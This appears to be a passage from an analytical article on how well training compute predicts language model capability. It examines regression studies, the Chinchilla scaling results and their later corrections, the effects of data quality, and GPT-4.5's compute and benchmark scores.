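Each model family had its own slope and starting level. The fit was close, with an R² above 0.9, meaning that the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in capability. This is a little weaker as evidence than it sounds, because open model families typically come in only three to five sizes, and a line can easily fit three points well. But the pattern recurred across families, including some trained mainly on code or on many languages.

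Training compute was a much worse predictor across model families. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of the smallest Llama 2, and tried to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, abilities that other researchers had called "emergent" because they seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Forecasts based on training compute were poor, while those based on the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks were far more accurate and held up on 20 newer models released after Ruan and colleagues had registered their predictions.

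The best predictor of a model's performance on a hard test was therefore its performance on easier tests, but those tests can be run only once the model exists. Training compute can in principle be known earlier, but it doesn't account for how well each developer uses it.

### How much of the credit goes to compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much that matters. Their sample was 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with compute calculated by the 6ND rule and scores from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They fitted the regression

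ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual

where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left-hand side, the log-odds of a correct answer, turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

To divide the variation in scores among these terms, Mertens and colleagues added them in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation, the developer for 14% and the release period for about 7%. The other 47% was unexplained. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45% and the unexplained share fell to 36%.

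The makeup of the sample partly explains the large residual. Most of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of one of 211 base models. Each version has the same compute figure as its base, so compute cannot explain differences in capability between versions of the same base.

The study's most prominent figure is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which measures something different from the 32%. Mertens and colleagues took the highest-scoring models of the earliest and latest periods, Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each model's own score between the terms of the regression. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of a single model's score, not of the difference in score between frontier models. Two models with identical compute could both have a share near 88% and still score quite differently.

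The same method can split the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. A roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress in methods 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. The remaining term was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicted for an OpenAI model of its size. But the compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an outside guess from the website LifeArchitect.AI, and it is eight times the largest estimate in Epoch AI's database. If it is too high, the regression overstates both the contribution of compute and GPT-4.5's shortfall.

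Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose figures came from that website, and again found that compute was the main driver. This check is weaker than it looks because they assigned 10^25.8 FLOP to the new top model, DeepSeek V3. That figure apparently counts all of its 671 billion parameters, although only 37 billion are active for any one token. Counting active parameters gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, only four times Llama 2 70B's compute. With the published coefficient of 0.79, compute would then contribute about 0.5 of the 1.8 improvement in log-odds between the two models, instead of the 1.5 they report. Their contributions for this comparison also don't add up to their total.

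### Differences between developers

The regression also gives each developer an efficiency factor, the amount by which a small developer would have to multiply its compute to get the same score. It equals 10^(developer effect / 0.79). Mertens and colleagues give 60.5 for Microsoft and 2.3 for DeepSeek, and the other values in this table follow from their coefficients.

| Developer | Efficiency factor | Statistically distinguishable from small developers? |
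| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | about 61 | yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | yes |
| 01.AI | about 23 | yes |
| xAI | about 13 | no |
| OpenAI | about 10 | no |
| Anthropic | about 9 | no |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | about 7 | yes |
| Google | about 6 | yes |
| Meta | about 5 | weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | no |

These factors do not reliably rank the companies by technical skill. The standard error for DeepSeek is consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to an eightfold advantage, and counting inactive parameters would lower its factor. Microsoft's factor reflects its Phi models, which are small and trained largely on synthetic text. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rest on a few models whose compute figures are mostly guesses.

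Efficiency also varies widely within each company. After adjusting for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between developers in the table. Knowing who trained a model improves a forecast, but the same company can follow an efficient model with an inefficient one.

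Efficiency matters most below the frontier. The least compute any major developer used to train a model that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally. However, Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking and distilling a larger model, and the lower figure appears to leave out the compute used to train that model, and so to overstate the saving.

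### Why a wide range flatters compute

Compute can be an excellent predictor of scores in one group of models and nearly useless in another, even if the same increase in compute raises scores equally in both. Suppose, for example, that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that everything else, including data, algorithms and post-training, scatters scores around that trend with a standard deviation of 7 points.

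Take a group of models whose compute is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over six orders of magnitude. The standard deviation of log-compute is 6/√12, or 1.73, so differences in compute alone spread the scores with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. The correlation between log-compute and score is

r = 17.3 / √(17.3² + 7²) = 0.93

Now keep only models within half an order of magnitude of each other, so that the largest has about three times the compute of the smallest. Compute now spreads the scores by only 1.4 points, while the other factors still scatter them by 7:

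r = 1.4 / √(1.4² + 7²) = 0.20

Compute accounts for 86% of the variance in the wide group and 4% in the narrow one. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Under the same assumptions, a model trained with twice the compute of a rival has a 62% chance of outscoring it. The chance rises to 84% with ten times the compute and 98% with a hundred times.

The example's numbers are invented but fairly realistic. Its scatter of 7 points corresponds to 0.7 orders of magnitude of compute. After removing differences between developers, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold efficiency gap, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude if the distribution is roughly normal.

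Forecasters mostly ask about the narrow group. They want to know whether one company's next model will beat a rival's, or whether a training run three times larger than the last will bring a noticeable improvement. A correlation across models ranging from tiny research systems to GPT-4 does little to answer either question.

Epoch AI describes the same effect in real data when it analyzes how closely benchmark results correlate. METR's measurements of task length cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order, so METR's results correlate strongly with other benchmarks. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks can rank models from such a short period in different orders.

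Range restriction weakens a correlation but should leave the slope of the trend unchanged. In the "Secret Sauce" data, the slope fell too. Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers at the median compute. A tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds among models below the median but only 0.47 among those above it. That would raise a model at 50% to 75% in the lower group and to 61% in the upper group. Compute may improve performance less at the high end. But errors in the compute figures would also flatten the slope, especially where the range is narrow, and the figures for the largest models are the least reliable.

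### What a budget makes possible

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how well the best models, rather than average ones, do at a given level of compute. They combined about 5,000 existing results with their own tests of 2,400 open-weight models, the latest from March 2026, on six benchmarks. For each model, they counted only the compute used to pre-train its base model. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above the scores of 98% of models at any level of compute. They did not use the single best score because it depends on luck and on how many people happened to fine-tune a model of that size.

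Their curves give these scores for 10^24 FLOP:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | following instructions | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | varied reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning across subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% |

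The best post-trained scores rose steadily with compute, but base models with more compute often scored lower than those with less. On MMLU-Pro, base models scored close to the best post-trained models with similar compute, while on IFEval and MATH Level 5 they scored far below them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than it predicts the model's performance before post-training.

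This is probably right, but some of the steadiness is statistical. A base model has one pre-trained score, which may be low by chance. Popular base models have many fine-tuned descendants (Llama 3 8B had 167 in the earliest period alone), and a score near the top of such a large group varies much less than a single score.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted the curves to one period and tested them on the next, a few months later. On four of the six benchmarks, at most about 4% of new models scored above the curve, compared with the intended 2%. Compute improved the forecasts only moderately. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the curves' error on later models was about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute.

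Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the old limit. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the beginning and end of their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These estimates hold the model's size fixed rather than its compute, and newer models of a given size often train on more text. Even so, a forecast based on an early curve for mathematics would have been badly wrong within a few years, whereas estimates of what a compute budget can achieve last longer for tests of knowledge.

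### Release dates, missing figures and leaked questions

Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so it is hard to tell which made them better. Release date alone predicts capability very well. Across 757 models, Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and capability, where 1 would mean that every newer model was more capable than every older one. A compute figure is therefore useful only if it improves on predictions made from release date alone.

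*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether compute carries information about capability that release date does not. Across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations (one model at two reasoning settings counts as two), release date accounted for about half the variation in the main capability factor. Zhu then took 58 configurations with known compute and removed the part of each score that release date could predict. This reduced the main factor's share of the variation common to all the benchmarks by 16.5 percentage points. Removing what date and compute predicted together reduced it by only 9.3 points, though the reduction should have exceeded 16.5 points if compute carried much separate information. Zhu thinks the two predictors probably overlap because later models are also larger. The evidence is weak because the sample is small and the estimates are imprecise.

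Ho and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing models within a family, which share methods. Across three generations of Llama, ten times the compute added between 0.28 and 0.46 units of capability, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. Compute therefore has an effect beyond that of release date. But with unchanged methods, ten times the compute would have closed only about a quarter to a half of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

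These studies also leave out many of the most important models. Denain's trends exclude OpenAI's o1 and many other top performers because they have no compute estimate, a common problem with closed models. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff note that they also test small models less often. The samples therefore consist mostly of open models, plus a few frontier models whose compute figures are guesses.

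Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, which rely heavily on inference-time compute, because their data did not capture it. This exclusion probably makes training compute look more important than it is. When they put these models back, training compute's share of progress at the frontier fell but remained the largest. Their data end in March 2025, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning, so the share could be lower now.

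Leaked test questions add another distortion. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, found that GPT-3 models and several open ones did surprisingly well on datasets released before their training data was collected and worse on newer ones, even after adjusting for difficulty. Leaks could exaggerate the effect of compute, because models that use more compute have usually been trained on more of the web, and their training data is more likely to include the questions.

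An extreme case in Zhang and colleagues' data is a fine-tuned version of the tiny Llama 3.2 1B that its creator named "Benchmaxx". It scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model with the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

They did check whether test questions had leaked into frontier models' training data, using AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. If its questions had leaked, models released afterwards should do better on it than predicted from their scores on an older mathematics test. Among 90 models, the newer ones did slightly better than expected. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15), but a small effect remains possible.

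### The case for compute

People who still rely on compute can accept most of these criticisms and reply that compute explains most of the gap between frontier models and small ones. In the "Secret Sauce" data, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. No developer's efficiency factor comes close to that, and shared progress over the whole period was worth a factor of only 7.5.

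Studies that hold methods fixed also support a link between compute and capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The length of task a model could complete followed training compute reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude, although the trend levelled off somewhat at the top. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy from compute without forecasting loss first, and found that a simple formula worked well.

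The weak correlation among frontier models is also not evidence that compute has stopped mattering. When companies train with similar amounts of compute, their models differ mainly for other reasons, but a company using a hundredth as much would probably fall far behind.

This reply holds for large differences in compute. It is little help in comparing two models whose compute differs by a factor of two or three, because the quality of the data and post-training can easily reverse their order. Even a hundredfold increase is hard to use as a forecast, because it takes nearly three years at the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, and developers change their methods in that time.

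## Gopher and Chinchilla: equal compute, different capability

DeepMind published two large language models, Gopher in 2021 and Chinchilla in 2022, that used almost the same training compute, and Chinchilla was clearly better. The comparison is unusually clean because one company built both models with much the same design and data. What mainly changed was how DeepMind split the budget. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters and trained on almost five times as many tokens. The 6ND rule gives

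Gopher: 6 × (280 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP

By this count Chinchilla used 17% more. But Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, also counted Gopher's operations in more detail and got 6.3 × 10^23. Which model used more compute therefore depends on the counting method, and the difference is too small to explain these results:

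| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (school reading exams) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, with five examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 80.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse on four. The way the compute budget was split probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. DeepMind also switched to a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), stored a more precise copy of the parameters and slightly changed the tokenizer. The first two changes clearly helped when Hoffmann and colleagues tested them on a model with 680 million parameters. Nobody has measured their effect at full scale.

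### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know which model size and number of training tokens give the lowest loss for a given compute budget. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and analysed the results in three ways.

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each. At every level of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss.
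2. They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the losses for one budget form a valley. Models to the left are too small to learn much from their text, and models to the right use up the budget before they have seen enough of it. Meta later used this method to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B.
3. They fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

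L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the lowest possible loss, the second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having only D tokens. For a fixed compute budget, N can grow only if D shrinks, so the best split is the one where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss.

The Chinchilla paper used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. They gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and training data should grow about equally. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated an exponent of 0.73, which would make the best model 155 times larger for a thousand times the compute, rather than about 32 times larger.

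The methods estimated the best model size for Gopher's budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gave rise to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter; Gopher had used about one. By the first method, Gopher's size of 280 billion parameters would be optimal only with 17 times its compute. Chinchilla was also a demanding test of the method, because its compute budget was almost 200 times the largest in the valley experiments.

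### Why Kaplan's rule was wrong, and an error in DeepMind's

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it as training goes on, and Kaplan and colleagues had not matched this decline to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs and found that it accounted for little. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, with an exponent of 0.84 on one of their two datasets, and then removed three other problems in turn:

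- Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation in the model's final layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. This omission understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiments and about 90% for the smallest. Counting the layer lowered the exponent to 0.71.
- Training starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than the small ones should have trained in total. The small models needed extra tokens just to get past it, so it looked as if data needs hardly grew with scale. A warm-up in proportion to model size gave 0.60.
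- Every model processed about half a million tokens between updates, so the small models made only a few hundred updates. Tuning this and the learning rate for each size gave 0.50, the same as DeepMind's result.

All three made small models look worse, or cheaper, than they were, and the error grew when developers extrapolated to models thousands of times larger. (Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the last problem and tried to adjust for it, which is why they published 0.73 and not the 0.88 they first measured.)

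DeepMind's paper had an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of points in a published chart, and found that DeepMind's formula fitted them badly. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had used 20 and the other two methods supported 20. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have added them up. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. And its confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. The corrected formula is

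L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The corrected fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which brings DeepMind's third method into line with the others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the original analysis under further changes and also upheld its advice. However, the ratio varies with the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which higher-quality text favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

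### A larger model that cost more and did worse

Microsoft and NVIDIA took the opposite approach to Chinchilla with Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, training a larger model on less data. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, explain that they continued to increase model size because earlier increases had brought gains. The model had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and a single copy took up 280 NVIDIA A100 chips during training. It trained on only 270 billion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 70% more than Gopher and 46% more than Chinchilla.

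Chinchilla beat Megatron-Turing on four of the five tests that allow a fair comparison. The margins were mostly small (80.8% to 80.2% on HellaSwag, 77.4% to 76.6% on LAMBADA), but Chinchilla led by 83.7% to 78.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Megatron-Turing won on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, by 82.0% to 81.8%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with Gopher, but Megatron-Turing should have won comfortably if compute were a reliable guide. Megatron-Turing also needs 7.6 times as much compute as Chinchilla to generate each token.

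The corrected formula shows where the money went:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.040 | 0.137 | 1.995 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

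These losses are calculated as if all three models had trained on DeepMind's data, so for Megatron-Turing they reflect only how its compute was split between size and text. Gopher was already large enough, and most of its avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Megatron-Turing's additional compute went into size, where there was little left to gain, so its predicted loss is only 0.005 lower than Gopher's. Its benchmark lead was also small. It beat Gopher on four of the same five tests, by at most 3 points.

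### Training past the optimum

Most developers now deliberately train on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Serving a model also takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it processes, so for a company with millions of users, a smaller model can be cheaper overall even if its training uses compute inefficiently.

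Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. This took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Chinchilla. According to the corrected formula, a model with 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss on 640 billion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta therefore used about 5.5 times as much training compute to get a model a quarter of the size. The smaller model saves about 5 × 10^10 FLOP per token in use, so the savings equal the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens.

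*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds this trade-off to the scaling law and concludes that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule advises. In the 47 models trained for the paper, quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens helped at such extremes, so Meta's choice may have multiplied the compute needed by more than 5.5.

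The practice of training models on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio has spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists 286 tokens per parameter for Llama 2 7B and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 484 per active parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta built for peak capability, had only 39. According to an August 2025 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio for open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 and was about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio in recent models. The training compute of a model trained this way partly reflects how cheap its developer wanted it to be to run.

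Very long pre-training may also make a model perform worse after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B did worse after fine-tuning when it had been pre-trained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is far fewer tokens per parameter, so a decline could still appear with longer training.

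### Changing only the data

Two models can also match in size, token count and compute but differ in capability because they were trained on different text. To measure this effect, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) created the benchmark described in *DataComp-LM*. They collected 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixed the model design and training settings at each of five scales, so that competitors could change only the training documents. For their own best dataset, they trained a simple classifier to recognise text resembling good explanations, using examples from sets of instructions with answers and from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest.

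They compared this dataset with FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered web dataset, by training 7-billion-parameter models on each:

| Dataset | Tokens | MMLU | Core score (22 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 26.3% | 38.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 37.3% | 41.9 |
| DataComp-LM | 140 billion | 38.3% | 44.1 |
| DataComp-LM | 280 billion | 50.8% | 48.9 |

At equal compute, the better data raised MMLU scores by 12 to 13.5 points. It helped slightly more than doubling compute did, since the DataComp-LM model trained on 140 billion tokens beat the FineWeb-Edu model trained on 280 billion on both measures. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gain, because the score rose slightly when Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and retrained the model.

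Li and colleagues' comparisons with other companies' models show larger savings but are less controlled. Their model trained on 280 billion tokens beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute. Another, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens with some added code and mathematics, scored 63.7%, close to the 66.2% of Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. Meta's models differ in more than their data, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on their dataset are weaker at code and mathematics.

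Finding better data also takes little compute. Datasets ranked in much the same order at small scale as at large scale. Results for models with 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 7 billion, and results at 3 billion had a correlation of 0.98 with those at 7 billion. A run at the smallest scale took 26 hours on one H100 chip, compared with 3,700 for the 7-billion-parameter models. A developer can therefore make an important improvement using compute that isn't counted in the figure for the final run.

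Newer experiments find gains of similar size. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that its method of choosing documents reduced compute by an average factor of 1.27 to 2.42, depending on the comparison method. Some of these gains may be narrow. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the largest average saving came from choosing documents to match the benchmarks used in the evaluation, so it is weaker evidence of general capability.

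Architecture, the design of the network, can matter as much. In March 2026, the research institute Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces some of the attention layers of the earlier Olmo 3 with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer tokens, and so with about half the compute. But according to Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* (2026), the new model also had an improved mix of data and a different learning-rate schedule, so the layers may not account for the whole saving. The accompanying paper, *Olmo Hybrid*, also reports more tightly controlled experiments that favoured the hybrid design.

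*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared how much data and models contributed to progress by combining open training recipes, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, with public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Data contributed most of the improvement, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. One reason for caution is that their experiments were small, and small experiments can miss most of a gain that grows with compute. For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the transformer's advantage over an older type of network grew with compute, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within its experiments.

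### How far off a compute-only forecast would have been

In early 2022, a forecaster with only the compute figures would have expected Gopher and Chinchilla to tie and Megatron-Turing to beat both. Instead, Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU. Gopher's split between parameters and training data wasted about half its compute, since by the corrected formula a 47-billion-parameter model could have matched its loss with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The benchmark gap looks equivalent to a slightly larger difference in compute, about threefold, if MMLU scores rise with compute at the rate Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much compute for a typical notable model of 2023, and less than 10 times as much over much of the range developers use. With training compute growing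 fivefold a year, factors of 2 to 3.7 correspond to about five to ten months of growth.

Someone who also expected developers to keep training on about 300 billion tokens, as they had for GPT-3 and Gopher, would have been much further off. With that many tokens, a model would have needed 2.2 trillion parameters and almost eight times Gopher's compute to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. Human forecasters did underestimate progress at the time. The 73 forecasters cited by Hoffmann and colleagues predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023, but Chinchilla had reached 67.6% by March 2022.

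Knowing the parameter and token counts separately would have fixed most of the error about Gopher, since the loss formula uses only those two numbers. It would not have helped with the DataComp-LM models, which had the same counts but scores that differed by up to 13.5 points. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of 3. This gives a rough limit on the error from differences in data for ordinary datasets, but not for the best ones.

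The errors can also cancel out. Llama 3 8B took about 20% more compute than Chinchilla and scored 66.2% on MMLU against Chinchilla's 67.6%, so a forecaster who expected similar scores from similar compute would have been right. But Llama 3 8B is about a ninth of Chinchilla's size and should have done noticeably worse with Chinchilla's data and methods. Two years of improvements in data and training made up for the performance Meta gave up by choosing a smaller model that costs less to run.

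## GPT-4.5: a large increase in compute that disappointed

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the company's largest model and used roughly ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI's much cheaper o3-mini, released a month earlier, still beat it on science questions, competition mathematics and a standard coding test. The extra compute did make GPT-4.5 better, but OpenAI was getting larger gains at the time from reinforcement learning on weaker pre-trained models. Many people concluded from GPT-4.5's results that scaling had failed, but figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 don't support that conclusion.

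### What people expected of Orion

After GPT-4, many people assumed that OpenAI would train a much larger and dramatically better successor within a couple of years, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (December 2024). By the end of 2024, The Information had reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Bloomberg had reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was late. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that pre-training as we know it would "unquestionably end", a year after he had called the data situation "still quite good".

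The research firm SemiAnalysis rejected the reports. It said that Claude 3.5 Opus had trained well and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller and cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with Orion. Understanding AI replied that both accounts could be true, reasoning that a company with a dramatically better model would have sold it at a high price, and that OpenAI already had customers paying $200 a month for its best reasoning model. Consistent with this reading, OpenAI sold Orion as GPT-4.5 at a very high price and within weeks announced that it would stop offering the model to developers.

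### A tenfold step

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's training compute. Its release post, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), mentions only a "new order of magnitude of compute". In a recorded conversation about the run, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, described aiming for "another 10x jump", and OpenAI staff said that each whole number in the GPT series conventionally meant a hundredfold increase. A tenfold increase is half of that on a logarithmic scale, which fits the name GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) considers it likely that the model was also an attempt at GPT-5.

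To turn "ten times" into FLOP, an outsider needs a figure for GPT-4. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* calculates one from reports about the model's size and, separately, about its hardware:

- With 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- With 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips running for 90 days at 33% utilisation, the total is 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

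The post's final estimate for GPT-4 is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2.5 × 10^26. Some outsiders guess instead that OpenAI used 100,000 H100s for three months. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or twice that if the chips ran in 8-bit format. The increase over GPT-4 was therefore probably between 10 and 30 times.

GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 log-odds below the prediction of Mertens and colleagues' regression, and these estimates also explain most of that gap. Mertens and colleagues assumed 4 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute. Using 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP instead lowers the predicted score by 0.95.

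A tenfold increase was slower than the trend. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and at the usual growth of four to five times a year, the largest training runs would have grown 15- to 23-fold in that time. OpenAI could not have spared enough chips for a hundredfold increase. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, probably for months, and the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

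### Scores, price and reception

OpenAI published GPT-4.5's scores beside those of GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model (one trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers):

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
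| SWE-bench Verified | fixing bugs in real software | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | paid freelance programming jobs | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU | exam questions in many languages | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |

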